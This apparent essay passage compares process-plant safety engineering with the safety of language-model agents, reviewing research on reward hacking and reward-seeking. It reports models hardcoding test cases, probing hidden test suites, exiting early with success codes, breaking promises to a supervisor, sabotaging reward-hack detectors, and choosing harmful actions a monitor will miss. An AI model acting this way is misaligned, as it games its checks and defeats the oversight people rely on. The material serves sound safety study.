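The heater's controller moves one flow, and the cooling agent chose 12 settings. A language model writes with a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 word fragments, so a command of 20 fragments has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to check one by one. The possible harms are also open-ended. An agent with access to a company's computers could delete a backup, publish a password or tell its user that a broken program works.

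Plant engineers couldn't list every constraint either. The cooling plants' first list was partly wrong, and the safety review at Texas City had ruled out the overfilling that later happened. But plants have a short list of actions, and limiting those actions can prevent harms that nobody foresaw. For example, a pump that can't deliver more than 60 t/h prevents every accident that needs a higher feed rate.

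The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is to take away a tool. This restricts the agent less than it might seem, because an agent with no email program can probably still send messages if it can run any code on a networked computer.

### Mass balances, tests and proofs

A mass balance can expose a false flow reading because mass is conserved whatever the controller does. No similar law connects how convincing legal advice sounds with whether it is right. A person or model grading the advice may have only other opinions to compare it with.

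Software and mathematics have much stronger checks. A proof checker verifies every step exactly, while even a good flow meter has some error. But the proof checker verifies only the statement somebody wrote down. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

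Tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs somebody chose. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases among the things current AIs routinely do to score well. A program hardcoded this way checks for the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

An agent may also be able to extract information about the tests themselves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the longer paper on Højmark's study, reports that the evaluation group METR saw this when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in that set-up.

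### Acting on beliefs about the grader

The largest difference is that a language model can represent the process that scores it. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents this process and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking, for example if it has learned a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. A reward-seeking model, meanwhile, behaves well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

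The heater's controller can gain only from flaws in its own sensor, model and objective, whereas a reward-seeker can look for a new flaw in every task. In one test, a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Watching its behaviour doesn't settle the matter either while the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a coding style f and a rival authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other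 copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Then

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the rival prefers f).

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison includes the rival because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might adopt the style after inferring that users would like it too.

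Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted the style that users preferred. When engineers at Naantali fed false analyser results to a refinery's control system, they didn't have to worry that it would notice the test and behave better.

The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

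They then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader believed to reward finishing the task | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

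The late checkpoint kept its promises more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so it would have looked like the better model in an ordinary honesty test under that belief.

To validate the method, the group trained three models, each to please a different known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. It also measured a mean gap of 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less for a second reward-hacking model, whose training to cheat had been less effective.

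The results cover mostly coding tasks and a single lineage of unreleased checkpoints, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. In some environments the models often failed to recall the implanted beliefs. Something about the documents themselves could also have favoured one authority.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the original result, because the attempt was a course project on a different model, and o3 probably had far more reinforcement learning. But it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

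A model can notice that it is being tested and still do what its user wants, so awareness of a test is not the same as reward-seeking. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often one Olmo model remarked that it was being tested.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues try to measure what training favours rather than infer it from arguments. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures behind it. They checked it on several training pipelines and models.

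A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, with which biologists track a trait through a population. In a simple case, if a share p of a model's attempts shows the trait, the trait grows at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

With a reward advantage of 0.2, this is 0.05 when half the attempts show the trait and 0.002 when one in a hundred does. If none do, it is zero, and the trait can't spread however much reward it would bring. The paper tested the equation on a simplified problem in which a hidden quality of each action determined the reward and the trait only tended to accompany that quality. The trait still spread, and the equation closely matched its spread.

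Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In an invented example, each success multiplies the odds of the habit behind it by 1.01, and training includes 1,000 successes. A habit that suits only one environment earns the same reward there as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, but the general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer. With one environment, both grow equally, so the general strategy stays 1,000 times rarer. With 100 environments, each specialised habit gets about 10 successes and its odds grow by a tenth, while the general strategy can be reinforced by all 1,000 and its odds grow about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up about 19 times as common as each specialised habit.

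*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in another toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. Engineers would normally expect varied tests to make a controller more reliable, and varied training does remove habits that work in only one setting.

The prediction still needs testing on the largest training runs. This kind of accounting also requires someone to define a trait and recognise it when it occurs, which is difficult if the trait is a way of thinking that the model doesn't write down.

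### A coding agent that learned to cheat its tests

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking can change an agent's behaviour on other tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks. One trick was to end the program with a success code before the tests finished. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. For example, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking in 12% of the runs in which it worked on that code.

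Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers got better results by adding a line to the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in the training tasks. The model still cheated on more than 99% of those tasks, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

A repair like this, known as inoculation prompting, would not work in a plant. Telling the heater's controller that it may exploit its thermometer would change neither the feed nor the wear on the tube. In the language model, the same cheating earned the same reward, but the model learned something different from it. The repair is only partial, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking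 in Non-Production RL* has since rebuilt much of the experiment with open programming tasks so that others can examine it.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* takes the idea further. It assumes that some flaws in the reward will always remain, and proposes giving the agent a harmless form of reward-seeking for those flaws to reinforce, in the hope that they won't reinforce a more dangerous motive, such as a desire for long-term power.

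### Limits that don't depend on motives

Safety engineers have an answer to much of this. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, in which every component may have worked as designed. For example, the computer in Kletz's batch reactor did what its programmers intended. Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and argued that safety depends on the people, organisations and procedures around a model as well as on the model. From this point of view, an agent's motives are another uncertainty, and the remedy is to enforce limits from outside the agent. Whether an agent is mistaken, reward-seeking or hostile, it can't upload a file from a computer with no network connection.

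The argument is strongest for barriers of that kind. It is weaker when the barrier is a monitor that judges the agent's actions, because the usual calculation assumes that the agent and the monitor fail independently. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and the agent's harmful actions are accidents, one in a hundred gets through. If the agent can predict what the monitor will miss and chooses only those actions, nearly all of them get through, but a test with randomly chosen harmful actions would still show a 1% failure rate. The heater's controller can't evade its trip this way because it has no model of the trip.

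Some harms also can't be prevented by an outside limit. Software can block a network connection, but it can't reliably block misleading advice, because recognising such advice takes the judgement the grader lacked.

It is uncertain how far today's agents would go to work around a monitor. Redwood Research describes the agents' efforts to score well by unintended means as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like the work of a system that cares about its score.
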